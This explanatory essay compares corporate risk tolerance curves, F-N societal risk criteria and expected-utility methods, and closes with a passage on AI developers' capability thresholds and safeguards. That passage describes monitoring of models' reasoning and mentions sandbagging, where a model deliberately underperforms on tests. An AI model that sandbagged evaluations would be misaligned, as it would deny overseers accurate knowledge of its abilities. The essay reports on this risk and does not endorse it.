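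This calculation is less exact than it looks. According to the guidance, it was unclear how the multiple should rise with risk. Lewis reports a typical figure of about £6 million per life in the British offshore industry, which would make the tank worth £324,000 before any multiple. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, also guidance for inspectors, adds that a judgment about gross disproportion should reflect the chance of many people dying at once. In practice, HSE starts from established good practice and expects firms to follow it regardless of their risk estimates.

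Under the ALARP rule, a firm below the upper line must still make any safety improvement that costs little relative to the lives it would save. The executives' tolerance curve does not require the example firm to spend more on safety once it is below that curve.

### Where the lines came from

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a graph for deciding where to build nuclear reactors. It plotted how often an accident might happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release. Accidents above a line he drew on the graph were unacceptable. The graph measured radiation rather than deaths, but it contained the essential idea that a regulator can tolerate small accidents more often than large ones. In the late 1970s the Dutch province of Groningen set similar limits, measured in deaths, for industries that handle dangerous goods, and the national government adopted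 the approach in the 1980s.

The UK point came from a single place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where several large industrial installations stood close to people's homes. HSE estimated the risk of a major accident there, and Parliament discussed its reports. After improvements to the installations, ministers judged the risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgment. A government committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods.

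Dutch engineers justified their numbers with accident statistics. The Technical Advisory Committee for Water Defences (TAW) used the "revealed preference" approach, which assumes that a country's accident record shows what risks its people accept. TU Delft's chapter uses a baseline yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000, about what young men face in traffic. People accept about 1 in 100 when they climb mountains by choice, but only about 1 in a million from a factory nearby. A policy factor, β, accounts for this difference and is 100 for mountaineering, 1 for driving and 0.01 for living near a factory.

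TAW then limited the national total for each kind of activity:

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country, σ(N) is the standard deviation of the number of deaths per year, and k is a weight for risk aversion that TAW set at 3. To derive the limit for one chemical site, suppose the country has 1,000 independent sites and each has a yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. Such accidents are rare, so the expected number of deaths is tiny compared with the standard deviation, which is about N√(1000p). With β at 0.03 the limit is 3 deaths, so 3N√(1000p) must be no more than 3. Solving for p gives p ≤ 10^-3/N^2, which is the Dutch line.

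The slope of 2 therefore comes from limiting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to N but only with the square root of p. (TU Delft's worked example obscures this. It gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths, when the correct value is about 1.)

This derivation is weak evidence that the line is in the right place. The chapter says only that the formula matches the Dutch rule if β is 0.03, which is not one of the values it lists for particular activities. The line would be nine times stricter with the value listed for a factory (0.01) and eleven times looser with the value for flooding (0.1). It also depends on how many sites the country has. The calculation shows that the rule is consistent with a plausible view of accident statistics, not that the statistics require it.

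In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, Schaerlaekens (2025), who works for the government of Flanders in Belgium, criticizes the whole approach of basing risk limits on what people have tolerated in the past. The criticism draws on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Accident records show which risks people took given the alternatives they had, so using those risks as a standard favors the status quo. People might tolerate a dangerous ferry because there is no bridge, but that would be little evidence of what they would accept from a chemical plant that could easily be built elsewhere. The Canvey Island judgment has a similar weakness, because ministers were deciding about existing installations that would have been expensive to close or move.

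### Why the UK allows 500 times the Dutch frequency

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line permits 0.4 accidents per million years and the UK point permits 200, which is 500 times as many. Lewis found that regulators' upper limits differed by more than a factor of 100, and thought the Dutch limit restrictive enough to raise a question about its merits. Regulators set the Dutch and UK limits to answer different questions, so the gap does not show that the British government values its citizens' lives less.

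If the UK point is on a line with a slope of 1, that line starts at one accident in 100 years, ten times the Dutch starting frequency. The steeper Dutch slope makes the Dutch limit another 50 times stricter at 50 deaths. The gap between the two limits grows with the size of the accident, from 100-fold at 10 deaths to 10,000-fold at 1,000.

The slope of 2 reflects the view that society dreads one accident that kills 100 people more than 100 accidents that kill one each. O'Donnell reports that an HSE review of the literature found little evidence for this. People react more strongly to some accidents than others, but apparently because of dread, blame and what they infer from an accident about future dangers. The number of deaths alone does not predict the reaction. A later report for HSE found some qualitative support for treating large accidents differently, but concluded that the balance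 of opinion was against giving them extra numerical weight. HSE's 2009 trial lines accordingly gave large accidents no explicit extra weight.

The criteria also differ in scope. HSE's covers everything one company runs at one location, or a whole pipeline or railway line, while the Dutch one was for individual facilities. HSE was thinking particularly of an existing chemical complex next to a housing estate, where breaching the criterion could mean closing the plant or moving the residents. HSE is much stricter about new buildings, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses does relatively little harm. Schaerlaekens similarly argues that planning limits in general can be far tighter than the risks people accept elsewhere, because good planning can avoid the risk with few disadvantages.

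Exceeding the two numbers also has different consequences. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes the Dutch line as an "orienting value", not a hard legal norm. Authorities could allow a plant to exceed it if they gave reasons, and TU Delft adds that they had to justify the risk even if it was below the line. In HSE's framework, a risk in the unacceptable region rules out the activity as a matter of principle, unless the firm can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A government can set a very strict line if exceeding it only requires an official to explain why.

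### Fifty sites above the UK point

The UK point was less binding than the word "intolerable" suggests. After 1999, operators of the most hazardous British sites had to report how many people a major accident could affect. HSE used this information to estimate societal risk around all of Britain's major-hazard sites, and O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 exceeded the point.

If each of the 50 sites had the maximum frequency of one in 5,000 years, there would be a 1% chance each year that one of them had an accident that killed 50 or more people. All the sites were estimated to be above that maximum, so the true chance must be higher unless HSE's caution had inflated the estimates. HSE has to assume in its estimates that a site holds all the dangerous material its permit allows, which it may not.

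HSE did not close the 50 sites. Its guidance told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce improvements where societal risk was the only problem. HSE asked operators to make low-cost changes voluntarily and expected them to make larger ones when they replaced old plant.

A limit on each site does not limit the national total, because nothing limits the number of sites (Schaerlaekens and Derbaix, 2022, *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*). If all 1,400 sites were at the UK point, every site would pass, but the country would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every three and a half years. A company that gives each division a separate loss limit has the same problem. The Dutch derivation handles the problem better because it starts with a national total and divides it among the sites.

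### What regulators require now

Societal risk lines are now little used in the UK. In 2009, HSE planned to bring societal risk into its planning advice within a couple of years, after trials with three local authorities and seven sites. Its current method, updated in April 2025, has no F-N line. HSE draws three zones around each site, based on the yearly chance that a person there would receive a "dangerous dose", one that would kill about 1% of the people exposed. The boundaries are 10 in a million for the inner zone, 1 in a million for the middle zone and 0.3 in a million for the outer zone. HSE then ranks the proposed building by how many occupants it would have and how vulnerable they would be. It advises against ordinary houses only in the inner zone, but against a large hospital or a football ground in all three. The number of people therefore affects the advice only through this ranking.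 HSE can only advise, and the local planning authority makes the decision.

The Netherlands dropped its societal risk line from national law on January 1, 2024, when the Environment Act (*Omgevingswet*) took effect. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that authorities still test the risk to an individual at each location, but that "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas replace the societal risk test. An attention area is a zone where people indoors may need extra protection from an accident.

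Dutch officials had complained about the societal risk line for years. In a report on managing societal risk by area, the Ministerie van VROM, then the ministry for housing and the environment, cited two government advisory councils that found the line hard to apply and hard for many people to understand. The line is drawn on a graph, but planners want a number or a boundary on a map. The councils also thought it unfair that a filling station selling liquefied petroleum gas faced the same limit as a chemical complex with many installations.

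Dutch national law no longer prescribes the old orienting value for societal risk, 10^-3/N^2, but towns can still use it, and some local rules do. Under the province of Zuid-Holland's guidance, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024), planners check whether a new development in an attention area could push the societal risk above the orienting value. If that is plausible, the risk must be calculated. A municipal rule in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette for Dutch municipalities, also defines the orienting value as the reference for judging societal risk.

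Hong Kong still has two societal risk lines. The government introduced interim guidelines in 1988, adopted them in 1993 and added them to its planning standards in 1994, according to *The Environment*, an official account of its policies. If an existing installation does not meet the guidelines, a government committee considers how to reduce the risk. It can have the operator store less of the dangerous material or move the parts that might leak. It can also rezone land or stop public housing projects nearby, or refuse a license for a larger stock.

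Flanders has the strictest regime of these, according to Schaerlaekens and Derbaix. It allows no part of an F-N curve above its line and has no ALARP region below it. A site that exceeds the line must explain its safety measures and add more, and may lose its environmental permit or have to shut down part of its operations.

Many European governments do not use an F-N line. EU law requires suitable distances between hazardous sites and homes but leaves the method to each country. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (Christou, Gyenes and Struckl, 2011) sorts the methods into four groups. Germany used fixed distances for each type of substance. Until 2003, France planned for the worst credible accident without calculating how likely it was. It then joined Italy in using a mix of numbers and categories. Only some of the countries that calculate probabilities set a limit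 on societal risk.

### The Flemish criticism

The hard Flemish limit has produced a problem that softer regimes mostly avoid. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix compare a site's societal risk to a bucket that fills up as people move in nearby. Each new block of flats adds a little, and nobody objects until the bucket is full. Authorities then refuse the next applicant, even if the project would add much less risk than ones they approved earlier. A new safety measure at the plant, or just a new calculation, can make room again. Because the rule doesn't weigh a project's benefits against the risk it adds, it can reward whoever builds first.

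HSE saw the same difficulty and deliberately avoided such a limit, judging each development on its own. With this approach, many small additions can together leave a dangerous plant surrounded by people. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix give the example of Toulouse, where the city grew around chemical plants that had moved away from it four times since 1675. An explosion at one of them in 2001 killed 30 people. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix prefer Hong Kong's approach, in which planners study the plant and the future use of the land around it together, before the risk reaches the limit. The Flemish Government has described a system of zones for new developments near hazardous sites, but it expressly does not intend the system to control societal risk.

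Flanders also has an absolute limit on casualties, and a site fails if an accident there could exceed it, however unlikely the accident is. Critics call this illogical, because a company can make a disaster a thousand times less likely and still fail. Schaerlaekens defends the limit with an ordering of rules from Rescher: first dismiss possibilities too remote to be realistic, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimize expected deaths. On this view, a realistic accident with more than 1,000 casualties is a catastrophe to avoid at any probability. The dispute is then over which scenarios are realistic enough to include in the calculation, and Schaerlaekens wants officials to publish that list. This approach is more honest than drawing a line down to one in a billion years, a frequency that no data could confirm.

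Schaerlaekens also objects when officials apply a line drawn for one activity to another. Flanders has applied its limit for chemical sites to hydrogen and gas filling stations and to wind turbines. Dutch researchers applied the chemical line to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where the risk greatly exceeded it. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix conclude that the line was unsuitable for airports, not that the airport was unacceptable. HSE likewise limits its criterion to major industrial installations and doubts that it is valid for a burst dam or a stadium crush, let alone for events that could kill millions.

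They are probably right about Schiphol, since an airport brings benefits that a chemical store does not. But the reasoning is risky, because if a government drops a limit whenever an important activity breaks it, the limit protects people only from unimportant activities. A firm does much the same when it raises its tolerance curve because compliance looks expensive. One safeguard is to decide in advance which activities a line covers. Another is to make developers or officials justify the added risk case by case, as Schaerlaekens and Derbaix say is done in New South Wales and the Netherlands. Evans and Verlander also object that passing or failing a line can be an inconsistent test even within a single industry.

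### Corporate curves and F-N lines

A company can draw its own F-N line, but that line may in effect be a corporate tolerance curve. Lewis imagines a company that thinks it would struggle to survive if accidents killing 10 or more people happened more than once in 10 years across all its sites, or if accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. The line through those points has a slope of about 1.5, close to the middle of the range that regulators use. The company then divides the frequencies among its 30 sites.

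At 50 deaths, each site's share is about one accident in 3,200 years, about one and a half times the frequency HSE calls intolerable. The company's line is based on how many deaths the company could survive, which depends on how shareholders, regulators and the press would react. It is therefore a poor guide to what the neighbors would accept.

The insurance that would bring the example firm within its executives' tolerance would leave its F-N curve exactly where it was.

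| | Corporate risk tolerance curve | F-N criterion line |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The firm's executives, usually with the board's approval | A regulator or government |
| Whose losses count | The firm's own, usually after insurance | Mainly people outside the site |
| Unit | Money lost in a year | Deaths in one accident |
| Legal force | Usually none, though EU law fixes one point for insurers | A firm limit in Flanders, guidelines in the UK and Hong Kong, and a local reference value in parts of the Netherlands |
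| Treatment of benefits | Executives weigh them informally when they choose the curve, and can reconsider if safety costs too much | Mostly implicit in where the line is; in the ALARP region, the cost of each safety measure counts against the lives it would save |
| What follows a breach | The firm reduces the risk, insures it or raises the curve | Depending on the country, safety measures, limits on building nearby, a written justification or the loss of a permit |

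## Replacing the line with a utility function

Many decision analysts would skip the tolerance interview. They would list the firm's options, estimate each option's possible gains as well as its losses, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility function scores every amount of money by how good or bad it would be for the firm. Expected utility is an option's average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

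Their main complaint is that a tolerance curve ignores what the firm gets in return for a risk. The executives in their example refused a 10% chance of losing $40 million without asking whether the other 90% would bring $1 million or $1 billion. With a utility function, the firm would take the risk if the reward were large enough.

The case for averaging scores comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they showed that anyone whose choices obey a few rules, or axioms, chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and another is that a choice between two gambles should not depend on an outcome they share. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2022), a review of the field, describes such axioms as assumptions that people accept as logical guidance for their decisions.

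### One number for caution

The usual choice is the exponential utility function:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R)

Here x is the money the firm gains (negative if it loses) and R is the risk tolerance coefficient, in dollars. R is a single number, not a curve, and a smaller R means a more cautious firm. Doing nothing has a utility of zero, so the firm should take a gamble whenever its expected utility is above zero.

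An analyst can estimate R by asking for the largest x at which you would accept a coin toss that wins x or loses half of x. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance*, a post that credits the decision analyst Bob Clemen, describes this method. The answer is roughly R (more precisely, 96% of R). A firm with an R of $33 million would accept a toss to win about $32 million or lose $16 million, but would turn down $40 million against $20 million.

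This is much quicker than asking about three or four losses. But it relies heavily on the formula, because an answer about a coin toss for $16 million then determines how the firm should treat a 1% chance of losing $300 million.

### The ceiling that R implies

Suppose a gamble loses the firm L with probability p and otherwise gains it G. Its expected utility is

p(1 − exp(L/R)) + (1 − p)(1 − exp(−G/R)).

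As G grows, exp(−G/R) shrinks toward zero, so the utility of winning never exceeds 1 and the expected utility of the gamble cannot exceed 1 − p·exp(L/R). That limit is negative when p is above exp(−L/R), so the firm then refuses the gamble however much it could win.

Delquié (2008), in *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain R to people who find it abstract. If L is the largest loss you would tolerate a 1-in-20 chance of, R is about L/3, because exp(−3) is about 1 in 20. Delquié recommends this as another way to elicit R and to check whether the exponential function suits the decision.

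Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, reported that top executives typically had an R of about one-sixth of their firm's equity. For the example firm, that is $33 million.

| Loss | Highest acceptable chance, however large the gain | Highest acceptable chance if the gain is $30 million | Executives accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 86% | 79% | 30% |
| $40 million | 30% | 20% | 8% |
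| $200 million | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.5% |

The $30 million in the middle column is about a year's profit. At the two smaller losses, the ceilings are far above the executives' limits, but this doesn't mean the executives are too cautious, because the ceilings are upper bounds for a single gamble and a gamble well below its ceiling can still be terrible. For example, a 29% chance of losing $40 million and a 71% chance of winning $1 million would cost the firm about $11 million on average. The executives' 8% limit would match the utility function if the gain were about $7.5 million.

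At $200 million the order is reversed. The executives accept a 0.5% chance, twice what an R of $33 million would allow however much they were paid to take the risk. R would have to be at least $38 million to justify that chance, and at least $65 million to justify running the plant as it is, with an uninsured 1% chance of losing $300 million.

An analyst could also calculate R from each of the executives' limits by treating the limit as the most they would accept, however large the gain. The implied R is $4 million at the first point, $16 million at the second and $38 million at the third, so no single exponential function fits all three. The executives' preferences may not be exponential. They may also have been imagining modest gains when they judged the smaller losses, which they accept routinely in ordinary business.

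The ceilings also differ from a tolerance curve in that all the possible losses of a gamble share a single allowance. A tolerance curve has a separate limit at each loss, and reaching one leaves the others unchanged. Under the utility function, a 15% chance of losing $40 million uses half the allowance, so the firm can then accept at most a 0.12% chance of losing $200 million in the same gamble.

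Snow (1985) made the connection in the opposite direction, deriving a utility function from a ceiling instead of starting with R. Snow considers the usual axioms too restrictive and the assumptions behind them unverifiable, and starts with a decision maker who wants an upper limit on the probability of ruin. That wish alone is enough to justify using expected utility. Any increasing utility function with a maximum will do, including the exponential.

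### Buying insurance with a utility function

The ceilings only rule gambles out. To choose between the options that remain, the analyst works out what each is worth to the firm as a fixed sum of money, known as its certainty equivalent. For a 1% chance of losing $300 million, the most the firm should pay to be rid of the risk is

R × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp($300 million/R)).

The firm needed about $166 million of cover for its plant disaster to stay within its tolerance curve at every loss. That cover would pay out $1.66 million a year on average. Suppose an insurer charges $3 million for it.

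| R | Most the firm should pay to remove the disaster risk | Most it should pay for the $166 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| $33 million | $147 million | $132 million |
| $200 million | $6.8 million | $4.9 million |
| $2 billion | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |

The figures don't depend on the firm's other risks, because the exponential utility function lets an analyst value independent risks one at a time. This is convenient, since drawing a loss exceedance curve requires simulating all the risks together.

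The first row is absurd, though. An R of $33 million implies that the firm should pay almost five years' profit, every year, to avoid a risk that costs it $3 million a year on average. If it counted only the $200 million of equity it has to lose, it should still pay $54 million. Howard's ratio may suit investments of ordinary size, but the disaster is nine times R, and for a loss that large the exponential formula gives far more weight to losses than any board would.

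The other two rows are both plausible, but at a premium of $3 million, the firm should buy the cover if its R is $200 million and decline it if its R is $2 billion. The tolerance curve would require the firm to buy the cover at any premium or reduce the risk some other way. The utility function takes the price into account, but the answer depends on who chooses R.

### Where Howard's ratio came from

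*Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) reproduces the data behind the ratio. In the mid-1970s, Howard assessed three oil and chemical companies and found R values of $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, or 15% to 17% of each company's book equity (its equity as recorded in its accounts). Two of his associates later suggested using a fifth of the company's stock market value instead. The two rules gave similar answers for those three companies because their shares were trading for less than book value.

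The rules no longer give similar values of R. For ExxonMobil in 2005, a sixth of book equity was $18.5 billion and a fifth of market value was $70.4 billion. Other researchers proposed setting R for an oil company's exploration unit at a quarter of the annual exploration budget, which Bickel put at $241 million. If ExxonMobil had considered a gamble in 2005 that could lose $5 billion, the ceiling on the probability of that loss would have been 76% by the equity rule, 93% by the market value rule, and about one in a billion by the exploration budget rule.

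An exploration unit's losses fall on its parent company's shareholders, who can bear them far more easily than the unit could. The unit might reasonably be more cautious than its parent if it had only its own budget to lose. If each unit uses its own R, one will turn down projects that another would accept.

### One function for the whole firm

Howard and other practitioners want the firm to declare a single utility function and use it for every decision. Carl Spetzler published an early attempt in 1968, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Spetzler interviewed 36 executives of one large company and gave each of them 40 hypothetical investments. In one, a $50 million project would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million. The project breaks even on average with a 45% chance of success. Some executives would invest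 with close to that chance of success, while the most cautious wanted 95%.

These people had worked together for years, yet whether a project was approved could depend on which of them reviewed it. Spetzler argued that the company needed a single policy, which its top managers should set as they set other policies. The utility function would not be "a direct product of the stockholders". Spetzler chose a logarithmic function, under which a firm becomes less cautious as its prospects improve, rather than an exponential one, under which its caution stays constant.

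The top executives took two meetings, several months apart, to agree on a policy. One of them argued for ignoring risk and going by the average return. The company could raise money at 10%, he said, and made enough investments for good and bad luck to even out. The group accepted this for investments of up to $300,000 and chose a more cautious function for those of around $5 million. Both choices were bolder than the average of the members' individual positions. The executives adopted the policy only as a trial and decided not to announce it to middle managers until they had seen more examples of its effects.

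### Diversified shareholders

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, questions whether the managers' own caution should count. In American law, directors owe shareholders a duty of loyalty, so they must make decisions for the shareholders' benefit and not their own. A shareholder who owns a tiny part of a company bears only a tiny part of its losses.

Smith's example is an investor with a personal R of $100,000 who has put $10,000 into a company worth $10 billion. The investor owns one-millionth of the company and so bears one-millionth of any loss. To match this investor's preferences, the company would need an R a million times the investor's, or $100 billion. That is ten times the company's value rather than one-sixth of it.

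Because shareholders differ, Smith derives only a range for the company's R, which must be between the lowest and highest values that any of its shareholders would choose for it. For a company whose shareholders keep no more than about 5% of their wealth in its stock, Smith concludes that R should be at least the value of the company. Smith gets Howard's one-sixth only by assuming someone whose personal R is one-sixth of their wealth and who has all of that wealth in the firm, which is true of some managers but few shareholders.

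If the example firm's value equals its $200 million of equity, Smith's minimum R is $200 million. The ceilings rise to 98% at $5 million, 82% at $40 million and 37% at $200 million. With that R, the firm should accept a 10% chance of losing all its equity in return for a 90% chance of gaining $43 million. Its executives, who would lose their jobs in that event, refused any chance of such a loss above 0.5%.

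Smith blames the low values of R partly on psychology. People feel losses more sharply than gains and tend to judge each gamble alone instead of as one of many, and companies' performance reviews reinforce both habits. An experienced analyst therefore pushes clients to take a broader view before accepting their answers. An interviewer asking about risk tolerance could do the same, but the result would be harder to distinguish from the interviewer's own opinion.

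Bickel looks for reasons why a company that serves its shareholders might still be cautious. Bickel finds that the costs of financial distress, such as losing customers who avoid a firm that may go bankrupt, justify very little caution, and that the extra cost of raising money from outside doesn't justify much either.

The strongest reason is executive pay. Shareholders want the chief executive to have a stake in the company because they can't observe how hard she works. A cautious executive will want more pay to bear that risk, so shareholders must pay more to run a riskier company. In Bickel's model, the company's R is the executive's own R divided by her share of the gains and losses. If the example firm's chief executive had a personal R of $1 million and her wealth changed by $25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the firm's R would be $40 million, or a fifth of its equity.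 One study of 478 large companies found an average change of $25 but a median of only about $6, which would give an R of $167 million. Bickel concludes that executive pay partly supports the rule of one-fifth of market value, and that one-sixth of book equity holds up only in extreme cases.

I find Smith's argument persuasive for a large company with many shareholders, but weaker for a firm whose owners have most of their wealth in it. Smith suggests that a small company could survey its shareholders. Howard found that risk preference was a practical concern in only 5% to 10% of business decision analyses, even with the lower values of R, so in many decisions it makes no difference.

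However, Smith deliberately considers only the shareholders. Contracts and the law protect employees and lenders, so the firm's objective leaves out their interests. The people who live near the chlorine tank have no contract with the firm, and a utility function for the firm's money counts their deaths only as a cost.

### Expected disutility

For accidents, the equivalent rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected disutility. An analyst multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by N^a, where N is the number of deaths, and adds up the results. If a is 1, the sum is the expected number of deaths. If a is 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that each kill one. Evans and Verlander prefer this approach to a criterion line.

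The power in the disutility function plays the same role as the slope of an F-N criterion line. If a plant could have only one kind of accident, with frequency f and N deaths, it is below the line F = C/N^a exactly when f × N^a is less than C. The two rules can give different results when several kinds of accident are possible, because the line limits the frequency at each number of deaths separately, while expected disutility is a sum over all the accidents.

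Suppose the example firm can afford only one of two safety measures that cost the same. Water sprays would keep chlorine from reaching the housing estate, preventing the accident that kills 200 people. A new loading bay would prevent the fires that kill two.

| Option | Sum per million years if a = 1 | Sum per million years if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,900 | 156,200 |
| Water sprays | 2,500 | 76,200 |
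| New loading bay | 2,300 | 155,000 |

With a = 1, the firm should build the loading bay, which saves more lives on average. With a = 2, it should install the sprays. The ranking changes at about a = 1.09, so a slight extra weight on large accidents is enough to favor the sprays. Regulators disagree about whether to give large accidents any extra weight.

Hong Kong's upper line does not help the firm choose, because the plant would still breach it at 50 deaths with either measure. The limit there is 20 accidents per million years, and the frequency would be 28 with the sprays or 30 with the new loading bay. Expected disutility shows how much good each measure does, but it doesn't show whether either is worth its price unless someone also puts a money value on each unit of disutility.

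### Howard's limit on imposed risk

Howard did not think a utility function was enough when one person's decision endangers another. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, he argues that nobody may impose a large risk of death on other people without their consent. Society would set a maximum risk, and a court could stop anyone who exceeded it, unless they could show they had insurance to pay for the deaths.

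The risk would be measured by the values of the person who faces it. Howard imagines offering someone money to take a pill that kills with a small probability, such as $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance. A person who would accept no less than $1,000 values small risks at a rate of $10 million per death. If that person lived on the housing estate and was certain to die whenever the gas reached it, their yearly chance of dying this way would be two in a million, and they would value that risk at about $20 a year. A court would compare that figure with the maximum.

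So one of the founders of decision analysis would still set a limit to protect the neighbors, but on the risk to each person rather than on societal risk.

### Why a line is easier to enforce

The best argument for keeping a line is that it is easier to explain, audit and enforce than a utility function. A director can challenge a 0.5% yearly chance of insolvency, but few directors told that R was $33 million would realize that it commits the firm to paying $147 million a year to remove its plant risk. Delquié's version is easier to grasp but describes only one point. For accidents, a sum of deaths raised to a power would be even harder to explain than an F-N line.

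Auditing a decision based on a utility function also means auditing the estimated gains. With an R of $33 million, the firm should refuse a 10% chance of losing $40 million if it would otherwise gain $5 million, but accept it if the gain would be $10 million. The managers who estimate that gain are often the ones who want the project, and a hopeful sales forecast could change the answer. The executives' 8% limit would stop the project in both cases. Someone could also underestimate the 10%, but with the limit an auditor would have one fewer number to check.

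A regulator has even less information. It can give an operator a maximum frequency for accidents of a given size and check the operator's estimates against it. To enforce the choice with the least expected disutility, it would have to know every option the operator could have chosen and what each would have cost. HSE already has this problem with the ALARP duty. A regulator could instead limit each plant's total disutility, which would be about as easy to check as a line, but it would be using a limit again.

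Decision analysts can fairly reply that an easily enforced rule may be a bad one. A firm that strictly obeyed its 8% limit would turn down a project with a 9% chance of losing $40 million even if it had a 91% chance of gaining $1 billion. A sensible firm could use the line to decide which risks go to the board and a utility function to compare the options there. Managers who wanted the $1 billion project would then have to ask for an exception, and the board could question their estimate of the gain.

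## Capability thresholds at AI developers

A risk tolerance curve and a utility function both need probabilities. For the example firm's chlorine tank, an analyst can use failure rates from similar tanks. Nobody can do that for an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic, because there are no past cases. The companies that build the most capable AI models have therefore mostly put off estimating how likely such a disaster is. Instead, they test what a model can do and base their safeguards on the results.

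Each company writes its rules in a safety framework, a public policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### From a harm to an ability

A developer starts with a harm severe enough to plan for, such as a biological attack, and defines a capability threshold as the ability a model would need to make that harm much easier to cause. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back until it has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the promise to halt development among the elements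 the policies share.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to create a threat from start to finish without human help.

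Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets similar thresholds. One covers help for someone with an undergraduate science degree. Another covers a model that could substitute for the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's safeguards for the first threshold include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, limits on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the screening.

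OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond the legal requirements and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must minimize the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was over the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws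 in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The safeguards were expensive. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies, and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. The model also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, before staff could use it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%.

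### What a test can show

A model's abilities are much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. A tester can have a model attack a set of well-defended computers and see whether it breaks in. There is no equivalent test for the yearly probability that somebody will use the model to shut down a power grid, which depends on who gets access, what they want and how quickly the grid's operators respond.

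AI developers also can't wait for a record of accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be global or irreversible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal and admits that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

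Thresholds also let a developer act under uncertainty without agreeing on a numerical risk estimate. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. Under this rule, OpenAI slowed work on Astra more than three weeks before reaching a conclusion. Executives with a 1% limit might have spent those weeks arguing about whether the risk was 0.5% or 2%.

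However, a model's abilities are hard to test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on the prompts, the tools and the other systems around it. A user with better tools may get more out of a model than the developer's testers did, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model could also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

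Some thresholds are hard even to define. Anthropic has one for automating AI research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be crossed if progress stayed steady only because AI's help made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that it would not.

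### A harm without a probability

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines severe harm to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. Britain's safety regulator also uses 50 deaths in its limit for industrial sites, but that limit includes how often such an accident could be expected to happen.

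| Who sets the limit | Severity | Highest yearly probability or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The example firm's executives | Loss of $200 million or more | 0.5% |
| EU law, for insurers | Loss of all the insurer's own funds | 0.5% |
| HSE, for one industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 |
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | None stated |
| Anthropic | "Existential threats" or destabilized global systems | None stated |

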